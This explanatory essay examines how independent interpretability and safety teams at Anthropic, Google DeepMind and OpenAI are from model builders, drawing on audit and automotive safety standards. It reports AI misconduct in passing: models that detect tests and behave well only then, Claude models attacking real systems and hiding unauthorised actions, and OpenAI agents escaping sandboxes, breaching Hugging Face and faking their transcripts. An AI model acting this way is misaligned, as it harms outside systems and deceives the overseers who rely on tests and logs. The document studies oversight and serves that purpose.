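# How independent are interpretability researchers from the teams that build the models they study?

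## What does independence mean for someone who studies a model from the inside?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, not only its outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, contains billions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights until the model predicts text well, and further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. When the model processes a sentence, each layer produces a new set of numbers called activations, which are roughly its intermediate results. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent and which of them cause the model to answer as it does.

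Most people who study the internals of the strongest models are paid by the companies that built them. This can be awkward because some of their findings reflect badly on the product.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report a finding of this kind in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they built a tool that turns activations into English. The tool has two halves, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which favors descriptions that carry information about the activation. When the researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model represented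 its situation as a test, although it had written nothing to that effect.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes, whether or not it says so, that someone is testing it. Such a model might behave well only in tests, and a tester who reads only its outputs couldn't tell. The descriptions can't be assumed to be true, though, because the training rewards them for helping the other half, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for being true. The researchers therefore checked their cases with other methods.

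Several other groups work on the same model. One team trains it and shapes its behaviour before release. Product engineers build the applications customers pay for, safety testers look for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, and policy staff deal with governments. These roles overlap. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, one team both develops training methods for Claude and tests the trained model, while Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* stress-tests models and prepares the results for policymakers.

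### Why this work depends on the builder

How much an evaluator can learn depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. Black-box access only allows someone to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets a researcher examine the weights and internal activity, and so trace computations, retrain the model or mount stronger attacks on it. Outside-the-box access covers related material such as code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

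Interpretability researchers can do little without a model's weights, because they need them to read its activations. Behavioural testers can do much of their work with black-box access, which often requires only an ordinary account. Many interpretability questions also require checkpoints, saved copies of a model at single points in its training, because the surest way to learn what a round of training did is to compare the model before and after. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied public checkpoints of models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the removal methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who only quizzed the models would have seen lower scores and might well have concluded that the removal had worked.

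Training data helps show where a behaviour came from, though researchers can sometimes manage without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents could succeed without seeing the training data that caused the fault. Computing power is harder to do without, because a tool made from two copies of the target model needs more of it as the target grows. Engineers also know things they never wrote down, such as that one batch of data contained errors or that somebody changed the reward in the last week of training.

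Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can study those models without depending on the builder for access. In one such model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron (a single unit of the network) that adds the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. They did this on a fellowship at Anthropic, but studying the model didn't require them to be there. Cammarata, who writes from Goodfire, an interpretability company outside the big labs, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Outsiders can therefore do serious work, but the companies with the strongest models keep the weights private,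 and someone who wants to know what a particular closed model conceals needs access to that model.

Researchers could reduce this dependence by using black-box testing instead. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that such testing works the same way on any system, requires little from the company, and yields results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Evaluation awareness weakens that last point, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives another reason for doubt. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey belongs to the team whose work the post promotes,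 but the OpenAI finding comes from a competitor. If the trend holds, more of the evidence about a model will be available only through white-box access, and evaluators will depend more heavily on whoever grants it.

### Six questions

A researcher who needs the company's weights, machines and engineers cannot be completely independent of it, so it is more useful to consider each aspect of independence separately.

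1. Whom does the team report to? It passes if its head answers to the board of directors, and fails if its head answers to the executive who has to get the model trained on time.
2. Who controls its money, computing power and pay? A five-year grant that the lab cannot withdraw is a pass. A budget that the head of product can cut after an unwelcome report is a fail.
3. What may it see? Researchers who can open any checkpoint and question any engineer pass; researchers who get whatever files the training team decides to send over do not.
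4. Who picks its questions? The team passes when its members look for deception in a model because they suspect it is there, and fails when a manager can tell them to drop the search and make the model cheaper to run.
5. Who decides what it publishes? An agreement under which the company may strike out trade secrets but no conclusions is a pass. If the legal department can hold back a paper because it would embarrass the company, the team fails.
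6. Can its findings stop a release? Suppose that, under a written rule, signs of hidden sabotage block the launch until someone has explained them: that is a pass. A report that executives may read or ignore is a fail.

Independence depends partly on access, because a researcher who sees only a selection depends on whoever chooses it. Full access doesn't guarantee independence, since a team can see everything and still do as its employer tells it.

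A team can pass some of these tests and fail others, as two imaginary teams illustrate. The in-house team is ten interpretability researchers at a large lab who work under the vice-president for training and hold company shares. The outside team is a small institute, funded by a foundation grant, that studies the same lab's model through the public interface.

| Question | In-house team | Outside team |
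|---|---|---|
| Whom it reports to | Fail: the vice-president for training | Pass: its own trustees |
| Money, computing power, pay | Fail: all three come from the lab | Pass: the foundation pays, though the grant buys little computing power |
| What it may see | Pass: every checkpoint, and the engineers are down the corridor | Fail: outputs only |
| Who picks its questions | Pass: the researchers | Pass: the researchers |
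| Who decides what it publishes | Fail: company lawyers clear each paper | Pass: the researchers |
| Can its findings stop a release? | Fail: executives may overrule it | Fail: executives need not reply |

The outside team passes four tests of independence and the inside team passes two. But the outside team could not have made the Opus 4.6 finding, which required copies of the model and access to its activations before release. The passes therefore can't simply be added up to give a score, and some are worth less than they seem. For example, the institute is free to ask whether the model hides anything, but it lacks the means to find out.

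The answers can also change over time. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* covers talks between OpenAI and Goodfire over a possible acquisition or partnership. An acquisition would move Goodfire's researchers well towards the left from the right-hand column. They would probably have better access, and OpenAI would pay them.

### The three lines model

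Companies in older industries also employ people to check their colleagues' work, and many organize this using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line delivers the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line consists of specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is the company's internal auditors, who are independent of management, examine the other two lines and report to the board. In a bank, roughly, a lender approves a loan, a risk department sets lending limits and queries loans that look unsound, and an auditor tells the board whether the limits work.

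The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines independence for internal audit, which it calls the third line, as accountability to the board, unrestricted access to people, resources and data, and freedom from interference in planning and doing the work. The board also approves the audit plan and provides the resources for it. These conditions cover reporting, funding, access and the choice of questions. They don't cover publication, because internal auditors write for the board and management rather than the public.

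The power to stop a release is also missing, but by auditors' standards, having it would make a team less independent. Auditors protect their independence partly by staying out of management's decisions. A team with its own veto over releases would share in those decisions, so it could no longer give the board a detached opinion of how the company makes them. A rule that requires a delay after certain findings avoids this problem, because the findings can then hold up a release without anyone on the team making the decision.

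Which line of defense would interpretability researchers belong to? Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, assigns AI research and product development to the first line, risk management, legal and compliance staff to the second, and internal audit to the third. Technical safety teams could take on second-line duties, but Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid this because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

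An interpretability team does not fit neatly into any one line. It does first-line work when it helps the training team find and repair the cause of a model's misbehavior, and second-line work when it examines a finished model and disputes the training team's account. To count as the third line, it would have to report to the board and, under the IIA's rules, decline to vouch for anything it had recently been responsible for, including a model it had recently helped repair. The IIA treats the lines as roles and allows one person to hold both first- and second-line roles, so it makes more sense to classify tasks than teams. The Anthropic team that Lindsey describes investigates misconduct after the fact and also tries to anticipate how training will shape future models, and those tasks could easily fall in different lines.

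The second line can offer only limited independence. According to the IIA's position paper, second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. A new version replaced that paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, and it defines the second line more loosely. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, quotes the new definition as providing "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", and objects that half the company now qualifies. The objection applies to interpretability, because a team could qualify for the second line on its expertise alone and never challenge anybody. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, does read the new version as requiring the second line to keep enough organisational separation to spot emerging risks, but how much is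 enough remains largely open to interpretation.

It is also unclear how well the scheme works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed it, but found no high-quality study of whether it helps companies reduce risk. The scheme is useful for describing where a team stands, but its popularity is only weak evidence that it works.

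### Too close or too far

Schuett collects several criticisms of the second line, two of which describe opposite problems. One is that its staff are too close to profit-seeking colleagues and adopt their appetite for risk. The other is that the staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, without realising it.

Both worries also apply to people who study AI models. On closeness, Schuett (2024) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who build a model often run the evaluations during its training. They have strong reasons to want it released and may unintentionally play down a bad result, though a separate team sometimes tests the model again before release. Interpretability probably leaves more room for this bias than a pass-or-fail test does, because the researcher has to decide what an activation means, and one who hopes the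 model is fine can usually think of a harmless interpretation.

Distance has drawbacks, as Schuett argued in the earlier article. Outside auditors may lack context, may not get sensitive material, and usually see a company at only one moment. IIA-Australia (2026) reports a similar problem among internal auditors, whose leaders warn that too much emphasis on independence has sometimes led audit teams to isolate themselves. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to audit's independence in the duties it shared with the second line. That is mildly reassuring at best, since the respondents were judging their own profession. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that technical access improves checks but also increases the risk of leaks,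 so even a company that wants to be open has to weigh secrecy.

If working closely with the training team biases findings, we should expect in-house researchers to describe the same evidence more mildly than outsiders would, or to leave the worst of it unpublished. If working at a distance from that team makes findings shallow, we should expect outsiders to miss faults that equally skilled insiders catch. Both may be true of the same lab, in which case moving its interpretability team further from the training staff would reduce bias but also cause the team to miss some faults.

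## Where do AI labs put their interpretability and safety teams?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) and OpenAI differ in how far they separate their interpretability teams from the staff who train models, and each moved a safety team to a different part of the company during 2026. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese labs may have other arrangements, so these three cases don't show how those labs are organized.

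Labs usually publish the names of their teams but not who can overrule or dismiss whom. Some answers to the six questions therefore come from job adverts, news reports and inference, and some questions remain open.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Research* page lists Alignment, Interpretability and the Frontier Red Team as separate teams. On paper, then, the team that studies Claude's internals is not part of the team that trains its character. The list doesn't show who the teams report to, though, and both could easily answer to the same executive.

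For years the interpretability team's long-term goal was to take a neural network apart into components that people can understand, and then work out how those components produce the model's behaviour. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring activations for misaligned thinking that the model doesn't put into words, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its root cause. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

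One of Lindsey's reasons is the worry, described above, that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. The other main reason is that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and somebody has to find out why. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which interpretability researchers try to work out. Lindsey's team has put significant effort into Anthropic's published investigations, including one into four incidents in which, by Anthropic's account, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems.

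This puts the researchers in a more awkward position than the old agenda did. Suppose Claude breaks into a stranger's server and Anthropic has to explain it to the public. The company would look careless if the cause was a reward that its own training team designed badly, but only unlucky if it was an ambiguous instruction from a user. Anthropic pays the people who choose between these explanations. That doesn't mean any of their explanations are wrong, but they wouldn't have faced this pressure when studying how a network does addition.

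The new priorities also bring the team closer to training. Lindsey wants to catch misbehaviour during training and to anticipate how training will shape later models. Both seem to require early checkpoints and regular conversations with the people running the training. So the team is probably allowed to see more than before, but it will find it harder to claim that it had no hand in making the finished models it examines.

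Lindsey presents the shift to new questions as the team's own judgment, and there's no particular reason to doubt that. But a company's troubles can change what a team studies without anyone giving an order, because once a model has attacked a real system, explaining the attack becomes urgent. We would learn much more about who is in charge from a case in which the researchers wanted to pursue a suspicion and management wanted them to drop it.

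The Alignment team has a clearer conflict of roles because it both trains Claude and tests it. It also works out what Anthropic calls the ideal "assistant" persona, so it decides what Claude should be like and then checks whether Claude turned out that way. An internal auditor could not do both jobs under the IIA's rules. Individual members may divide the jobs, which would reduce the conflict a little.

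This arrangement can help researchers find problems, because someone who built a training environment knows which shortcuts a model could have learned in it. But the team's blind spots in training will probably carry over to its evaluations. For example, if nobody on the team thought of a certain kind of dishonesty when writing the training data, they probably won't think to test for it.

Anthropic has people whose job is to push back. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the head of the Alignment Stress-Testing team introduced its work by citing a requirement for internal review in a then-new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The review therefore has some basis in written policy and doesn't depend purely on colleagues' goodwill. However, the policy is a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic can change.

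Senior safety staff also criticise the company in public. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). People who are afraid of their employer don't usually say such things. Still, a general warning about AI probably harms a lab less than a specific bad finding about a model it is about to sell, so the episode is only modest evidence about what the team could publish.

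The teams are also less separate than the list of names suggests. Hubinger, from alignment science, and Lindsey, from the interpretability team, both worked with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on the tool that turns activations into English. If the interpretability team disputed the alignment team's account of a model, its members would often be disagreeing with their own co-authors.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has moved the furthest. Heaton (2025), writing as a member of the team in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, described it as embedded in both the policy and research organisations. Its members built and ran the evaluations for the Responsible Scaling Policy. Small sub-teams on autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity worked out how a model could cause a catastrophe, tested models for the abilities this would require, and built safe demonstrations for experts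 and officials.

Thirteen months later, on 11 March 2026, Anthropic announced that the team would join two others in a new unit called the Anthropic Institute (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The other two study Claude's effects on society and on the economy. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, runs the unit as Head of Public Benefit. It started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic says the unit's purpose is to tell the world what the company learns about the challenges of powerful AI while building it.

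This seems to make the red team more independent, because its chief is no longer a research manager and publishing is now part of its purpose. But Clark is a co-founder, and few people have more at stake in the company's success. It is also unclear whether the team still runs the evaluations that Heaton described. Anthropic now features several projects on the team's page that are useful to others and also good advertising for what Claude can do, such as a vulnerability scanner for open-source software and security proofs for more than 100 software libraries.

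Anthropic moved three teams towards its public-facing side, all of which measure what Claude can do or how it affects the world. It left the interpretability team, which needs Claude's activations, in research.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change of direction a year before Lindsey's post. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and turned to what they call pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, a researcher starts from a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well and picks a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. The researcher then tries the simplest methods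 first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, before turning to new tools.

Their main example comes from a competitor, Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team found a direction that corresponds to evaluation awareness by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations as it worked, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

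Nobody could have run this experiment through a public chat window, so it is a good example of what access makes possible. The 8% may not be reliable, though. Nanda and colleagues point out that in such experiments it is hard to verify that the model changed its behaviour because it stopped suspecting a test, rather than because the intervention disturbed it in some other way. The safer conclusion is that the 0% was wrong and the true rate is uncertain.

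Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature will mean something to a person. The team improved the standard scores, such as how much of the model's performance survives when the re-expressed activations replace the originals, but found that these scores were a poor guide to whether the tool was useful. They had predicted that classifiers built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The tool was still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but the team cut back the work and wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors".

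Nanda's team at Google dropped its main line of research and published the reasons, so it evidently has a good deal of say over which questions it studies. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda mentioned having put the posts out at 4 a.m. the day before. That hardly sounds like a corporate announcement, although someone at Google may have cleared the text first. But the team was reporting that a research method, sparse autoencoders, had disappointed, and Google loses nothing when people learn that. A paper that found deception in Gemini, Google's own model, would be a better test of who decides what the team publishes.

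The two labs gave partly different reasons for similar moves. Lindsey stresses incidents and the declining value of written reasoning. The DeepMind team stresses slow progress towards the grand goal, and that models now show behaviour worth studying, such as scheming and cheating to earn reward. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that human-level AI arrives in two to five years.

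Researchers could once learn a lot from small or old models, but now they want the newest ones, which belong to their employers. They don't depend entirely on those models, though. Nanda and colleagues note that researchers can now train evaluation awareness into an open model, or give a model a hidden goal and challenge colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Such experiments show whether a tool can find a planted fault, but not whether the lab's next product has a fault.

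Pragmatism reduces independence in another way, which Nanda and colleagues don't dwell on. They want to judge interpretability by its results on concrete tasks, so whoever picks the tasks decides what counts as success. They warn that a badly chosen task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and miss every strategic lie. A task could also be badly chosen because it suits the business. Monitors that read activations and need little compute are good for safety, but a product team would also like to have them. A team that proves its worth through useful applications will get requests for more of them, and every request it accepts leaves less time to investigate things nobody asked about.

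Google made its larger structural change in 2026, when it moved its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which deals with governments and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the move will compromise the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats. Blueprint for Free Speech campaigns for whistleblowers, so it is likely to be alert to such dangers and may see them too readily.

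The responsibility team's move from the lab to a policy department raised fears about its access and its independence. People who leave the lab may lose easy contact with its engineers, and may have to request material they could once open themselves. The team no longer works for the people who build Gemini, who may have wanted the model finished, but its new bosses may want the model to look good. A policy department has to persuade regulators that Google's products are safe, and a document saying that they aren't makes this harder.

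The effect on interpretability is indirect if Nanda's team stayed in the lab. If its members found something alarming in Gemini's activations, the responsibility colleagues who might take up the matter would now be in another department.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams more often than the other two labs. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) lists three teams that OpenAI has broken up. The first, superalignment, worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, and its leader, Jan Leike, quit in 2024. The second worked on readiness for human-level AI. The third is the Preparedness team, though OpenAI disputes that it broke up that team.

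In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under one leader. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, cites a *Wired* report that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

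OpenAI's arrangement comes close to failing on whom the team reports to, because Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. When the two conflict, Glaese has to settle the matter privately before anyone higher up hears of it. How serious this is depends largely on how far Glaese is also responsible for getting models finished on time, which isn't clear from the title. The old structure also combined training and testing. Heidecke was responsible for alignment and rule-based rewards, which shape a model during training, as well as the tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Alignment team combines the same two jobs.

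A few weeks later, OpenAI and the *Financial Times* gave conflicting accounts of Preparedness, the team that assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and split its work among existing teams. OpenAI told The Next Web on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team, and that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story.

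The two accounts agree that senior people are in charge of separate subjects, but disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. For independence, the name matters much less than whether anyone below the top of the company still sees all the risks together and has the standing to raise an alarm about them. According to The Next Web, no single team does any longer. By OpenAI's account, Jain presumably does, and Jain reports to the vice-president for research and safety if the July arrangement still holds.

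The Next Web makes a reasonable case for splitting up such a team. A central risk team can let warnings get filed and forgotten, while the people writing the assessments sit far from the people who know the models. Putting biological and cyber risk analysts next to the engineers might fix both problems. This is the closeness argument from the previous section, and it has the same weakness, since the analysts will share the engineers' deadlines. OpenAI made the change ahead of an expected stock market listing and describes it as streamlining.

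In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a level the company calls critical. So someone inside the new structure could still hold a model back. But this is only weak evidence for either side, because OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and a single case a few days after the reorganisation may reflect the habits of the old structure more than the merits of the new one.

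This evidence doesn't show who oversees OpenAI's interpretability researchers. Glaese does, according to the July memo, if they count as safety staff, and Chen presumably does if they count as research staff. Either way they would be inside the research organisation, so the distinction matters less than it would have before the merger.

There is some evidence about how much OpenAI used its interpretability researchers after a serious security incident. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found that the words "interpretability", "activation" and "mechanistic" never occur in the resulting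 reports, which run to 91 pages from METR and 51 from OpenAI. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to fake or delete those transcripts, and METR judged that around 7% of the ones it evaluated contained some successful faking.

Henry concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody read the model's internals. A word count in a personal blog post is weak evidence for that, and someone at OpenAI may have looked without reporting it. Looking would also have been difficult, because METR could not query the main model involved and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry concedes that the tools are new, and cites the DeepMind team's admission that most of them work poorly on agents that run for a long time in complicated environments. But Lindsey's team at Anthropic now treats this kind of forensic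 question as a priority, and OpenAI's reported talks with Goodfire suggest that OpenAI may want more of this expertise than it has.

### Inside research, beside it, or outside it

The table applies the six questions to the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For OpenAI, it covers the safety teams as a whole because the interpretability researchers' position in the company is uncertain.

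| Question | Anthropic, interpretability | Google DeepMind, interpretability | OpenAI, safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it reports to | Unclear; a research team separate from Alignment | Unclear; a team within the lab | Vice President of Research and Safety |
| Money, computing power, pay | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| What it may see | Activations of models before release | Unclear for unreleased models | Unclear; the main model in the July incident was off limits even to staff |
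| Who picks its questions | Apparently the team, under pressure from incidents | Apparently the team | Unclear |
| Who decides what it publishes | Unclear; it has published unflattering findings about Claude | Unclear; it has published criticism of its own methods | Unclear |
| Can its findings stop a release? | Unclear; its tools contribute to audits before release | Unclear | A cyber finding slowed one model; OpenAI has not said who decided |

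The second row is the only one where all three get the same clear answer, which is a fail. The last row is nearly blank because a team's place in the company is weak evidence of its influence on a launch. That influence depends on who makes the release decision and what that person has to read first.

OpenAI's safety teams and Anthropic's Alignment team work inside their labs' research organizations. Their members can see the model early and fix problems they find, but they report to people who want it finished. Anthropic's interpretability team seems to work beside the people who train Claude. It has its own name and agenda but shares models and co-authors with them. DeepMind's interpretability team may be in a similar position. This arrangement preserves access to the models and leaves some room for disagreement. How much room depends on who is one level above the team, which neither lab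 makes easy to find out. Google's responsibility team now works entirely outside research, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is also outside it, though less completely.

Moving an interpretability team away from the teams that build the models hampers it more than it would most other teams, because its members can't work from a model's outputs alone, as a red team often can. That may be why Anthropic didn't move its interpretability team into the Institute when it set up the Institute. Putting a safety team in another department is the simplest way to make it independent of the builders, but for an interpretability team this is close to useless unless the team keeps its access to the model's internals.

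None of the 2026 moves put a team under a board of directors, where the IIA would want an independent team to report. OpenAI's safety staff moved under a research vice-president, Google's responsibility team under global affairs, and Anthropic's red team under a co-founder. The moves also came quickly. Dylan Scandinaro had run Preparedness for about five months when OpenAI reassigned its work, according to The Next Web, and Heidecke had led safety systems for about two years. An interpretability team with a sympathetic boss today could have a different one by the next model, even if its researchers did nothing to prompt the change.

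## How do carmakers separate safety analysis from development?

AI labs are free to move a safety team to another department. Carmakers have less freedom because, for safety-critical electronics, they follow ISO 26262, an international standard that sets how independent a checker must be according to how much harm the product could do. Although the standard isn't law, most contracts with electronics suppliers require compliance, according to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electronics industry's association. A German carmaker also has to pay for damage if it can't prove that it used state-of-the-art methods, and ZVEI treats full compliance with ISO 26262 as the minimum needed to prove this.

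### How ISO 26262 grades independence

Engineers start by listing hazards, such as brakes that don't respond at motorway speed. For each hazard, they estimate how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. Together, these estimates determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Anything below A is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs no safety management. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that engineers assign the ASIL to the safety goal that addresses the hazard, and that every requirement they derive from that goal inherits the ASIL.

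A higher ASIL calls for more cautious engineering. At ASIL C, for instance, the standard highly recommends software that degrades gracefully after an error, and at ASIL D it adds independent parallel redundancy. A higher ASIL also calls for a more independent check. Part 2 of the standard's second edition (ISO, 2018) sets out the rules for these checks, known as confirmation measures.

There are three kinds of confirmation measure. In a confirmation review, someone examines a key document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case (the written argument that the product is safe). In a functional safety audit, someone examines whether the developers followed the required processes. The functional safety assessment is the broadest, because the assessor judges whether the safety measures are suitable and effective, and whether they make the product safe.

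42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, part of a series on electronic parking brakes, gives the four levels of independence in the 2018 edition:

| Level | Who may carry out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended, but if the company does it, it should use a different person from the one who did the work |
| I1 | A different person |
| I2 | Someone from a different team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
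| I3 | Someone from a different department or organisation, independent in management, resources and release authority |

For the functional safety assessment, the independence levels usually given are no requirement at ASIL A, I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. Anyone applying the standard should check these against the table in a licensed copy, since most public accounts are second-hand. If they are right, the required independence rises steeply, from a colleague on the same team at ASIL B to someone outside that colleague's department at ASIL D.

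I3 covers two of the six questions almost word for word: whom the assessor reports to and who controls the money. Release authority is weaker than the power to stop a launch. It means that the assessor's department must not depend on the developers' department for release decisions, and the assessor then decides whether to recommend acceptance. The choice of questions is largely settled in advance, because ZVEI's main criteria for an assessor are the standard's objectives.

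### Who may assess an ASIL D brake

Suppose a supplier is developing software that controls how hard a car brakes, and a failure would be an ASIL D hazard. The engineer who wrote the software can't assess it at any level. A teammate would satisfy I1 but not I3. An engineer from the steering team satisfies I2 because they have a different boss, but still can't assess the software if both bosses report to the same head of chassis development.

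Someone from the quality department may do the assessment, as long as the department has its own management and budget and doesn't take orders from chassis development on releases. If the head of chassis development sets the quality department's budget, the assessor doesn't meet the requirement for independent resources, even if the organisation chart shows two separate departments. Someone from an outside firm may also do the assessment, even though the supplier pays for it.

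The outside firm is formally independent, but it may want to be hired again. ZVEI notes that nobody has established a qualification scheme for assessors and that carmakers don't expect assessing companies to be accredited, so the industry relies on experience and reputation. That could favor either strict or lenient assessors. A carmaker that may have to defend its brakes in court has reason to avoid an assessor who passes everything, while a supplier with a deadline may prefer one.

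Even a fully independent assessor depends on less independent people. In the process ZVEI describes, project members first review each other's work, and then auditors, for example from the quality department, examine the processes. The assessor typically relies on the results of both, and so may see mainly what people closer to the project chose to write down. Schuett raised the same worry about the second line's distance.

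*Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compared ISO 26262 with DO-254, a standard for aircraft electronics, and found a related gap. The two matched on the independence of process checks, but ISO 26262 requires independence only for confirmation measures, not for ordinary verification, which shows that a design meets its requirements. The paper gives this as one reason why verification under ISO 26262 provides less assurance than aviation requires. So in a car project, the developers can produce much of the evidence themselves, and only the people who check it must be independent.

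### The parent standard and the newer ones

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 has its own scale, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4, and also requires more independence as the risk rises. According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), separate roles and peer review inside the company may be enough at the lower levels, but at higher levels the assessors increasingly have to come from outside the development organisation. Intertek sells outside assessments for SIL 3 and above, so it has a reason to emphasise the need for them. Still, IEC 61508 seems to call for outside assessors more than ISO 26262 does, since under ISO 26262 another department of the same company can satisfy the strictest level.

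Intertek also reports that many companies discover the problem late, when the assessors work in the delivery teams and the reporting lines are fixed. Deciding who will assess a product is much easier before anyone has a result to defend.

Neither standard was written with neural networks in mind. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses this for cars in series production. It covers dangerous behaviour that results from an AI system's "output insufficiencies", for example when a perception system works as built but still misses a pedestrian. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that the risk is acceptable. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to a system that detects objects. But ISO states that its document does not focus on the details of specific methods such as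 deep neural networks, so it is not a guide to examining a network's internals.

Under UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive themselves, a company shows conformance through both a self-assessment and an independent one, according to ULSE's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the independent assessor may be an employee of the company.

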